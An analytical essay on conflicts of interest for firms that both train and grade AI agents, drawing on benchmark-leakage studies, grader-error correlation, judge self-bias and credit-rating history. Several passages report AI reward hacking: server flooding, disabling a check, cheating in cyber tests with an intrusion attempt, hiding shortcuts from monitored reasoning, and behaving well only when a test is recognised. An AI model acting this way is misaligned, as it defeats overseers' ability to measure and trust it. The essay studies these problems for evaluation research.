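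One can check whether an agent has become more capable in general or has only learned the vendor's style by comparing its gain on the vendor's test with its gain on tests by unrelated authors. A general improvement should raise both scores, while learning the vendor's style should leave the outside scores unchanged. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, made this comparison for the February model, and Mehta and colleagues made it for Surge's model. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

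| Model and training material | Gain on the vendor's test | Gain on tests by other authors |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6, 1,000 Surge tasks | CoreCraft: 11.4 | *τ²-bench* retail: 7.4; Toolathlon (long tasks with many applications): 6.8; BFCL (calling several tools at once): 4.5 |
| GLM-4.7, almost 2,000 Mercor tasks | APEX-Agents: from 17th place to 4th | Toolathlon: 8.0; GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional work): 7.7 |
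| Qwen3.5-397B, 1,928 Mercor tasks | APEX-Agents: 11.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work): improved; two academic question sets: no clear change |
| Unnamed models, Snorkel tasks | Insurance underwriting: 31.1 | None given |

The gains on outside tests show that the agents learned more than the test itself. Toolathlon includes work such as managing servers and grading coursework, which is far from customer support or corporate law. Robinson also found that GLM-4.7 improved most in medicine on another Mercor test, although its training had covered only law, consulting and finance. In the September run, Mercor replaced the software through which the agent used its tools, and most of the improvement remained. Snorkel AI advertises the largest gain, from 10.9% to 42.0%, but without an outside test, readers can't tell whether the improvement extends beyond the test it was measured on.

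Dividing 6.8 by 11.4 does not show that 60% of Surge's gain was real skill, because points on different tests are not the same unit. Training removed 15% of the model's failures on CoreCraft, 24% of those on *τ²-bench* retail and half of those on BFCL, where the model had scored 91% before training. By that measure, two of the outside gains were larger than the gain on Surge's own test. A smaller gain on an outside test may also mean only that the test measures something different.

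The vendors also chose which outside tests to report, and neither Surge nor Mercor included the most useful control, a copy of the same model trained on an equal number of another firm's tasks. Suppose one copy of GLM 4.6 trained on Surge's tasks and another on Mercor's, and both then took both firms' tests. If each copy did best on its own supplier's test, the size of that advantage would be a direct estimate of the fit between a supplier's training tasks and its test. The experiment would cost about as much as the ones the vendors have already run.

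Rankings may be unreliable after this kind of training. Surge's trained version of GLM 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on CoreCraft, but on Toolathlon it scored between Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Opus. Part of that mismatch existed before training, since the untrained GLM 4.6 already beat Haiku by 18 points on CoreCraft. Still, a business that looked only at CoreCraft would be misled about which model to buy for other work.

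### Familiarity with the type of task

Research on ordinary language models shows how much training on questions like those in a test can raise scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, both differences shrank to half a point.

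The researchers also reproduced the effect by training some of the older models on similar questions, which gave those models leads of about 9 and 22 points over the rest. Giving every model the same training removed the leads again. Question format alone also affected the results. On two other tests, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, but they scored higher than older models when the same questions were multiple choice.

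Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in mathematics. Specially trained versions of one model had outscored the original by an average of 27 points. When they let every version, including the original, practice on the test questions, giving them the correct answer to only one, the average gap almost vanished. Models that had learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model kept their lead, so some training does add ability beyond familiarity with the task.

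Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task malpractice, and there is no reason to consider buying tasks from Mercor or Surge malpractice either. A law firm wants an agent that knows how to search mail and spreadsheets. But a ranking then reflects both an agent's ability and how much of this practice its developer bought. Giving every agent the same practice before the test would make the comparison fair, but an outside evaluator usually cannot train the leading commercial models.

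In January 2026, Vidgen and colleagues reported a best score of 24.0% on APEX-Agents. By late that year, Mercor listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. General progress in AI probably accounts for much of the rise, and Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks in the benchmark's new version also raised scores. They add that the new ranking broadly agrees with other tests, which is some evidence that the order is not greatly distorted. But developers could also train on the public test tasks and on related tasks in Mercor's catalog, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed to the rise.

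### Unequal access

Leakage distorts a ranking most when some developers have much more access than others. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its organizers were not selling training environments. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

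Singh and colleagues tested the effect of the Arena's data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not how much any particular developer gained.

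Some developers could also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. A firm that sells private test runs, as Toloka does, could give its customers the same advantage if it lets them choose which scores to publish.

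A dual-role firm could produce the Arena's inequality through its price list alone. A developer that pays for exclusive tasks gets practice that its rivals cannot buy. If the tasks are non-exclusive, the developers that can afford the most tasks have the advantage, and a small developer with a good agent may rank below a richer one with a worse agent.

### Why safety scores are more exposed

An agent gains little by recognizing that it is in a skill test. It may notice that the consulting firm in an APEX-Agents world does not exist, but it still has to work out the right growth strategy. Many safety tests instead check whether an agent refrains from something harmful, such as leaking a customer's data. Refraining takes no special ability, so an agent can get a perfect safety score by behaving well only in situations that look like tests.

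Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of real situations where it has the opportunity. If it recognizes 80% of the test scenarios and behaves well in all of those, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 2%. This is the earlier formula with *q* = 0.8, *a* = 10% and *b* = 0, but here *b* can fall to 0 without the agent becoming any safer in use.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a test may stop predicting how models behave in real use if they recognize the test and act on that knowledge. It distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment. A task that makes agents suspicious is less of a problem if they meet the same kind of task in real use, because they will be equally suspicious there. Environment cues, such as an invented company's unusually tidy files, appear only in the test.

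An agent trained in a vendor's environments could learn to behave safely only when it sees cues from those environments. If training penalizes leaks in a simulated shop, the agent may learn never to leak data, or it may learn not to leak data in places that look like that shop. A safety test from the same vendor would give it the same high score in either case. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can select for concealment. It lists experiments that control what a model sees during training as work still to be done, so the effect of purchased environments on safety scores remains an inference.

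The inference is plausible because little of what Xi and colleagues' models learned in one environment carried over to others. It also matters more for safety than for skill because errors in a safety score are harder to notice. A business that buys an agent with an inflated skill score will see bad memos within weeks, but an agent that leaks data once in 10,000 conversations could work for months before anyone learns that its safety score was wrong.

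## When the author of the grading also judges the result

A test made up entirely of tasks the agent never saw in training can still mislead readers if the same grader is used for both. The *τ-bench* grader, for example, cannot detect whether the customer agreed to a refund before the agent issued it, so training with it does not teach an agent to ask first. If an evaluator then uses the same kind of grader to test the agent with new customers at a new shop, the results will not reveal premature refunds, however common they are.

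This is a form of self-review, but it can fail without the reluctance an accountant may feel to find mistakes in her own work. Even if the people who wrote a grader are eager to find its faults, their test can still find none, because the agent has already learned to avoid everything the grader detects.

### What training leaves behind

Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of unsafe action, and a vendor's grader catches 90 of them. A developer buys the vendor's environment and trains the agent until it no longer does any of those 90. The vendor then tests the agent with the same grader and finds nothing, although ten kinds of unsafe action remain. The grader has not changed, but the share of the agent's unsafe behavior that it catches has fallen from 90% to zero.

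Suppose an outside evaluator tests the agent with a different grader, which would also have caught 90 of the original 100. This grader will find about nine of the remaining ten if its errors are unrelated to those of the vendor's grader, but none if both graders miss the same ones.

Most real pairs of graders fall somewhere in between. A correlation coefficient, *ρ*, measures how far their errors coincide, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. When each grader misses 10% of the original actions, the share that both miss is

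0.1 × 0.1 + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*

Out of 100 kinds of action, both graders miss 1 + 9*ρ*, so the outside grader finds 9(1 − *ρ*) of the ten that the vendor's grader misses.

| Error correlation (*ρ*) | Found by the outside grader, of 10 | Missed by both graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.56 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |

The example assumes that training does not change the ten missed actions. An agent might stop doing some of them because they resemble actions the grader penalizes, or do more of them if they help it earn a high score.

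### How often graders make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the 0.56 in the table in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked language models to pick the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, about as often as the graders in the example, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The estimate comes from only 400 comparisons, and its plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68 would mean that the outside grader finds between three and five of the ten. Picking the better answer is also a different task from spotting unsafe actions. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the three models were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

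Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem. Among the six frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was 0.07. But the small models were right only two-thirds of the time, so an evaluator that used one to look for missed faults would also have to check many false alarms.

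Other studies suggest that better models will not fix this by themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

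Some grading errors may come from the rubric rather than the model applying it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. One possible explanation is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric, though the data could not distinguish this from several other explanations. If that explanation is right, an outside evaluator that applies a vendor's rubric with a different model will have the same omissions.

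### Judges that prefer models they helped to train

A grader can also have preferences that an agent may pick up in training. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) simulated two companies whose annotators write training answers for developers and later judge the developers' models. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators at one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those at the other. Each answered the same 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each compared the two sets of answers. Neither company leaked anything about the test.

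| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini converted these counts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess. Each model's rating was 44 points higher when its own company did the judging. A model with a 44-point lead wins about 56% of comparisons. A difference of that size could easily change the order of a close leaderboard.

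They also calculated a self-bias for each judge by dividing the difference between the two judges' counts for a model by the sum of those counts. This gave 12.90% for GPT-4o and 10.51% for Claude, and they suggested that the gap might reflect different ways of judging. But both percentages come from the same difference of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. The differences have to be equal because every preference one model loses goes to the other. The experiment shows that the judges disagree in the direction self-bias predicts, but not how much of the disagreement is due to each judge. If the Claude-trained model really was better by 61 to 39, for example, then Claude judged fairly and all of the bias was GPT-4o's.

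The larger limitation is that the simulation used language models as annotators. A company may employ hundreds of people who disagree with one another, and any taste they share is probably weaker than a single model's. Written guidelines could make their judgments more uniform, but the simulation did not test that.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with three judges, two student models and 30,000 training prompts. Their bias score is the average of the two self-bias percentages, so Bansal and Maini's result would be 11.7% on the same scale. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each judged the students they had taught, the score was 23.6% for one student model and 27.9% for the other. For the pair GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero, so the effect is common but not universal.

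The bias depended heavily on how the student had learned and how closely the judge was related to the teacher. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 with a Mistral student.

| Relationship between the judge and the student's training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
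| A close relative of the judge, from the same model series, wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative from the same developer wrote them | 2.8% |
| The student learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The last row most closely resembles reinforcement learning in an environment, where an agent learns from a grader's verdicts and does not copy the grader's writing. A firm that sells only tasks and graders may therefore have a fairly small bias of this kind. A firm that also sells expert answers for agents to imitate is closer to the first row.

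Li and colleagues also had some human judgments, which help with the question Bansal and Maini's design left open. They collected comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the trained model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points.

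The judges did little better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, so deliberate favoritism does not explain the bias. Much of it came from style. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style without changing their content roughly halved the bias score for GPT and Gemini. The bias was smallest on questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. Grading an agent by checking a shop's database should therefore be less vulnerable to this bias than grading a legal memo against a rubric.

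### Faults in working graders

The APEX-Agents rubrics checked only whether the correct information appeared, so an agent could give several answers and pass if one of them was right. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning" and write that Mercor discovered it in early July 2026, about half a year after the first published results. While it revised the test, Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that scattergunned.

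To fix the fault, Mercor's researchers labeled 1,407 rubric items by hand and used them to develop a new judge. The new judge gives no credit for a hedged item, and some older models lost more than 20% of their score. It also rejects more correct items than the old one did, 8.0% compared with 5.3%. Mercor sells training tasks with rubrics of the same form, so models may have earned credit for hedging there as well. Bennett and colleagues describe changes only to the test.

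The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found faults in other organizations' graders by rereading logs from its own past evaluations. In CVE-Bench, a security test, an agent must exploit a specific software flaw, and the grader looks for an effect on the target server, such as a crash. GPT-4o skipped the flaw and sent random data until the server stopped responding, which counted as a success. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that would not have fixed the problem properly. In one task, the bug made a built-in check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check.

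Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's tests, but the original graders had counted every case as a pass. CAISI found these cases with a second grading system, which it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models read the full record of each attempt along with the intended solution, and people then checked the cases that the models flagged as successful cheating. The models may well share many of their errors, but they succeeded because they had different evidence from the original graders, which looked only at the final result. A reviewer who read the conversations in the *τ-bench* shop would likewise notice a refund that the customer had not yet approved.

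CAISI's *Background* to the same work describes an especially clear way to expose a faulty grader. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute reports, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every model it examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute asked the models about their attempts afterward, the models described the behavior as wrong less than half the time. A setup error made one model's task impossible. That model ran code on an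 outside internet service to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The institute reviews its records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results.

### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

Evaluators often read an agent's written reasoning because it can reveal a shortcut that the final work conceals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

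Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by counting terms related to hacking, fell by 61% over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that Google examined, where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

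If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. An evaluator who counted only what the model wrote about shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. The faults that the grader missed roughly quadrupled here, whereas in the earlier example they stayed the same during training.

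This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model, but the mistake would be easy to repeat. A vendor might sell a grader that reads an agent's reasoning and penalizes any talk of breaking rules, then search the same agent's reasoning for signs of unsafe intentions. The search would find fewer signs the more effectively the training had suppressed such talk.

### Whether builders find the faults sooner

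Firms that build environments can reply that they are in the best position to find grader faults because they watch training. An agent in training makes a huge number of attempts, and if a loophole earns a high score, the agent will use it more and more. A fault that a careful reviewer might overlook can become obvious within days. One founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Google's comparison also supports this reply, since only someone with records from the whole run could have seen the silent shortcuts increase.

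But the firm that builds an environment often doesn't see the training, because customers run the environment on their own computers. Barber and Denain report that vendors don't always know how customers use what they buy. One founder found it hard to say whether customers were using the firm's environments for reinforcement learning or to collect successful attempts. In those cases the developer learns about the loophole, and the vendor learns about it only if the developer passes it on.

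A builder who watches training still needs a way to tell whether an agent has made real progress or exploited a loophole, because both raise the score. *CoT Monitoring*, by researchers at OpenAI, says that human monitoring of agents' actions had so far been the only general remedy for reward hacking, and that it was unlikely to keep working as those actions grew more complex. Watching training therefore helps most when the builder already has a second way to judge the result.

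Public cases do not clearly show that builders are better than users at finding flaws in their tests. Mercor found the hedging problem itself, but Applied Compute had been training models on Mercor's tasks since at least January, six months before the discovery. In SWE-bench Verified, users noticed that agents could look up future fixes in the software's version history. They could then check how much this had affected the leaderboard because the records of past attempts were public.

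The reply also doesn't solve the original problem. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example watches training, discovers five of the ten kinds of unsafe action its grader missed, and corrects the grader. The developer retrains the agent, which becomes safer but still takes the other five kinds of unsafe action. The vendor's test still reports none of them, while an outside grader with unrelated errors would find four or five.

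Whoever runs the test can still use what builders learn from training. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that its reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solutions, and it suggests that test creators share these on request. A vendor could give an outside evaluator its solutions and a list of every loophole it has found. CAISI also recommends scoring with checks that are hidden from the agent. A vendor could keep such checks out of everything it sells and use them only in testing, but if the same people wrote the hidden checks and the ones it sells, they may have missed the same problems in both.

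## Payment by the rated party: evidence from credit rating agencies

For about half a century, companies that sell bonds have paid credit rating agencies to rate them. Economists have studied how this arrangement affects the ratings. The agencies also sell other services to some of the companies they rate, which makes them the closest precedent for a firm that both trains and certifies AI agents.

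### How issuers came to pay

In 1909 John Moody published the first letter grades for corporate securities, in a book on railroad bonds. Public information largely explained the grades. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields rose on bonds that Moody had graded lower than their market prices implied. Investors demanded a higher return to hold these bonds, so issuers, the companies that sell bonds, had a reason to care about their grades.

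Investors originally paid for ratings. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official list of recognized agencies, and lawmakers and regulators began to rely on those agencies' ratings in their rules. Mergers had reduced the list to three firms by the early 2000s.

Issuers can shop for ratings by turning down a proposed rating they dislike and trying another agency. An agency typically collects its fee only if the issuer lets it publish the rating (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, *The Credit Ratings Game*, 2010). In 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on."

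Banks that assembled complicated securities could also redesign them to get a better rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that these banks had free access to the agencies' rating software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. A developer that trains its agent on a published test has a similar advantage.

The agencies then began to sell advance opinions, which told a company what rating it could expect after, for example, a merger or a share buyback. S&P introduced this service in 1997 and Moody's in 2000. Fitch, the third large agency, held back at first. Its chief executive said in 2001 that an agency that has guaranteed a company a top rating will find it harder to change its mind later. Fitch introduced its own version the next year. Baghai and Becker (2018) recount this history in *Non-rating revenue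 and conflicts of interest* and add that the analysts who gave the advance opinions also produced the actual ratings.

### When reputation is enough

Agencies have a standard reply to worries about issuer payment. Their ratings are worth buying only while investors trust them, so no single fee is worth a scandal. Whether this is true depends on the amounts involved. An agency that cares only about money is tempted to inflate a rating when

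revenue at stake > *pV*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and *V* is the future business it would then lose.

Suppose an evaluator of AI agents charges a developer $0.3 million for a rating. If it inflates the rating, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $20 million of future business, an expected loss of $1 million. This is more than the fee, so inflating the rating is unprofitable. Now suppose the developer is also considering a $4 million training contract with the evaluator and will sign it only if the two firms are on good terms. An honest but disappointing rating would then put $4.3 million at risk, which is more than the expected loss from inflating the rating, so inflating it becomes profitable.

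| Case | Revenue at stake | *pV* | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating fee only | $0.3 million | $1 million | Honesty |
| Fee and a $4 million contract, both certain to be lost after an honest rating | $4.3 million | $1 million | Inflation |
| The same, but an honest rating adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the contract | $0.7 million | $1 million | Honesty |
| Fee and contract both certain to be lost, but a scandal would also cost $80 million in other training sales | $4.3 million | $5 million | Honesty |

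The example assumes that the evaluator earns the same profit on each dollar of revenue, that it loses all of *V* if caught, and that inflating the rating secures the fee and the contract. It also assumes that the evaluator inflates ratings only when it calculates that doing so is profitable. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiments tended to favor their clients even with no contract to protect, so ratings may be somewhat biased even when honesty is more profitable.

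The last row of the table could apply to a large dual-role firm. For Mercor, losing even a small part of its training business would cost far more than $20 million. But a developer buys training tasks to improve its agent, and may not care much whether the seller's leaderboard is fair if the tasks are good.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency examines an investment and privately reaches a conclusion that is correct with probability *e*. If the agency knowingly gives a good rating to an investment it thinks is bad, investors find out only if the investment defaults (fails to pay what it owes). They ignore the agency's ratings from then on. The chance of being caught is therefore *e* multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If the agency is right 80% of the time and one bad investment in 16 defaults, the chance of being caught is 5%, as in the example.

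The model predicts more rating inflation during booms, when fewer bad investments default and more investors accept ratings without checking them. It also predicts more inflation for issuers that bring an agency a lot of business. Adding a second agency can make the market less efficient, because issuers can then choose the higher of two ratings.

Bolton and colleagues consider two remedies together. Issuers would pay before they learn the rating, which removes the reward for inflating it, and agencies would publish every rating an issuer requests, which prevents shopping. For a dual-role firm, advance payment would secure the $0.3 million fee whatever the rating, but the $4 million training contract would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

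Issuers who shop for the highest rating can bias published ratings even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed this in 2009 to explain why ratings became inflated only decades after issuers began to pay for them. They argued that as securities became more complex, honest agencies disagreed more, so issuers gained more by choosing among their ratings. Suppose two agencies make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of one notch, a single step on the rating scale. The higher of the two ratings will be more than half a notch too high on average. For a simple bond, with errors a fifth as large, the bias will be about a tenth of a notch.

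*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014), by contrast, presents a model in which concern for reputation leads agencies to publish sound ratings even though issuers pay. The simple condition above is compatible with either conclusion, depending on the sizes of *p*, *V* and the revenue at stake, so only data can settle the question.

### The switch to issuer fees

When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, Moody's was already doing so and rated many of the same bonds, which makes it a good comparison. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterward, the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in bond quality should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why the difference disappeared.

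S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. This lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The increase occurred only for bonds that would probably bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, such as those with weaker credit. A conflict of interest is therefore the most likely explanation, but the comparison with Moody's does not establish which of S&P's two standards was more accurate.

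Other evidence on fees is weaker. Baghai and Becker cite a study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no statistically significant relationship between fees and ratings among US bonds whose issuers had disclosed what they paid. The sample was too small to rule out a relationship.

Charging investors creates a different conflict. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want a high yield but face rules that make low-rated bonds costly to hold, so they also benefit from a generous rating. Businesses that paid for a safety rating of an agent they had already bought might likewise prefer a reassuring result.

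### Agencies that sell other services to the companies they rate

Baghai and Becker's study comes closest to the situation of a dual-role firm. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required rating agencies, including local affiliates of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, to disclose which rated companies also buy other services from them, such as risk management advice or consulting. Baghai and Becker combined these disclosures with ratings from 2010 to 2015, which gave them 26,760 observations, each covering one company, one agency and one year. Of the 7,083 companies, 473 bought other services at some point.

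Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, and adjusted for the possibility that some agencies were more generous than others in general. Simply comparing companies that bought other services with companies that did not would have been misleading. Within the same industry, the buyers had ratings about three notches higher, but many of them were large, profitable companies that deserved good ratings.

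This removed most of the difference. Agencies that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. Companies that spent more received higher ratings. Payments from the previous year were also associated with higher ratings, possibly because the agencies valued the whole relationship and not just the latest payment.

The difference was about one notch for companies whose agencies disagreed and that were close to an important threshold, such as BBB−, below which Indian mutual funds may not buy bonds. A small favor would be most valuable in these cases, but Baghai and Becker urge caution because they used the ratings themselves to select this group.

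Companies that an agency had advised were more likely to default over the following year than other companies with the same rating. Their default rate was about one percentage point higher, compared with an average of 3.8% for all companies in this part of the study. If their higher ratings had been justified by something good the agency learned while advising them, they should have defaulted no more often than the others. This test is less rigorous than the first because a default happens to a company and not to one of its ratings, so the test had to compare different companies.

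The results are weaker for financial companies than for others. Outside the financial sector, the difference was about a quarter of a notch. Among financial companies, which account for 40% of the observations with paid services, it was 0.08 notches under the strictest method and could have been due to chance. Larger payments by these companies were still associated with higher ratings.

The median client paid only about 520,000 rupees a year, or roughly $7,600 at the exchange rate Baghai and Becker used, while contracts for training environments often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The bias in agent ratings would not necessarily be proportionally larger, since a small consulting payment may have been a sign of a much larger relationship. The agencies provided the other services through separate subsidiaries and had formal policies to protect the analysts, but these measures did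 not eliminate the difference in ratings.

Baghai and Becker could not determine whether the bias arose because the agencies favored their clients or because the clients learned from the consulting how to get better ratings from the agencies' models. Either could happen in agent testing, and either would inflate the scores that readers see. The second would happen if a developer bought training tasks and learned from them what the seller's graders reward.

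### Ratings before the financial crisis

The best-known rating failures involved collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank creates a CDO by pooling loans or bonds and dividing the income from them into layers called tranches. In the years before the 2008 crisis, many of these loans and bonds were backed by mortgages. Investors in the safest tranche are paid first. The bank can sell more of the CDO at a high price if an agency rates a larger share of it AAA, the top grade.

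Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model supported rating AAA with the share the agency approved. The approved share was larger in 84% of cases, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA share, the average was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% as approved. In the fifth with the largest share, the two averages were nearly the same.

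The experience of a CDO's manager or extra protection such as insurance could justify departing from the model, but Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by either. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, so the model had been more accurate than the final ratings. The agency had also been lenient about its own definition of AAA, since only 1.4% of the AAA tranches before April 2007 met its published standard for default risk.

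This study has no data on what each bank paid, so it cannot link the adjustments to revenue. A later paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), offers some evidence about motive. It compared two departments of one agency, one that issued new ratings and one that monitored CDOs afterward. The departments had different financial incentives, and the department that issued ratings made more favorable assumptions. The CDOs that benefited most from those assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

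Shopping probably contributed as well. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had rejected a stricter second opinion. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found a pattern among tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P that shopping alone could not explain. They suggest that the agencies may also have relaxed their ratings in response to competition.

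The CDO market met the conditions under which reputation is a weak check on rating agencies. Defaults were rare while house prices were rising. Eleven banks also arranged 92% of the CDOs based on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), so offending one of them could lose an agency many deals. AI developers are a similarly small group of customers.

Ratings still contained useful information. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends issuer payment, notes that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among CDOs and mortgage-backed securities. In Baghai and Becker's sample, no company rated AA or AAA defaulted within a year. This is good evidence that agencies could tell safer debts from riskier ones, but an agency that raised every rating by three notches would still rank the debts in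 the same order. A business deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use also needs the level of its rating to be accurate.

### Rules on advice, sales and ownership

The main US rule on these conflicts, SEC Rule 17g-5, permits some of them if agencies disclose and manage them, and prohibits others (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The table adds hypothetical equivalents for agent testing.

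| Situation | Treatment under Rule 17g-5 | Equivalent in agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer pays for its rating | Allowed with disclosure and written safeguards | A developer pays for a safety rating |
| The issuer also buys other services | Allowed with disclosure and written safeguards | The developer also buys training environments |
| The client requesting the rating supplied at least 10% of the agency's revenue in the previous year | Prohibited | A rating requested by one of the evaluator's largest training customers |
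| The agency or the analyst owns securities of the rated company | Prohibited | The evaluator owns shares in the developer |
| The agency advised on how to structure the security | Prohibited | The evaluator helped to design the agent's training |
| Sales staff try to influence the rating | Prohibited | Sales staff ask testers to reconsider a customer's score |

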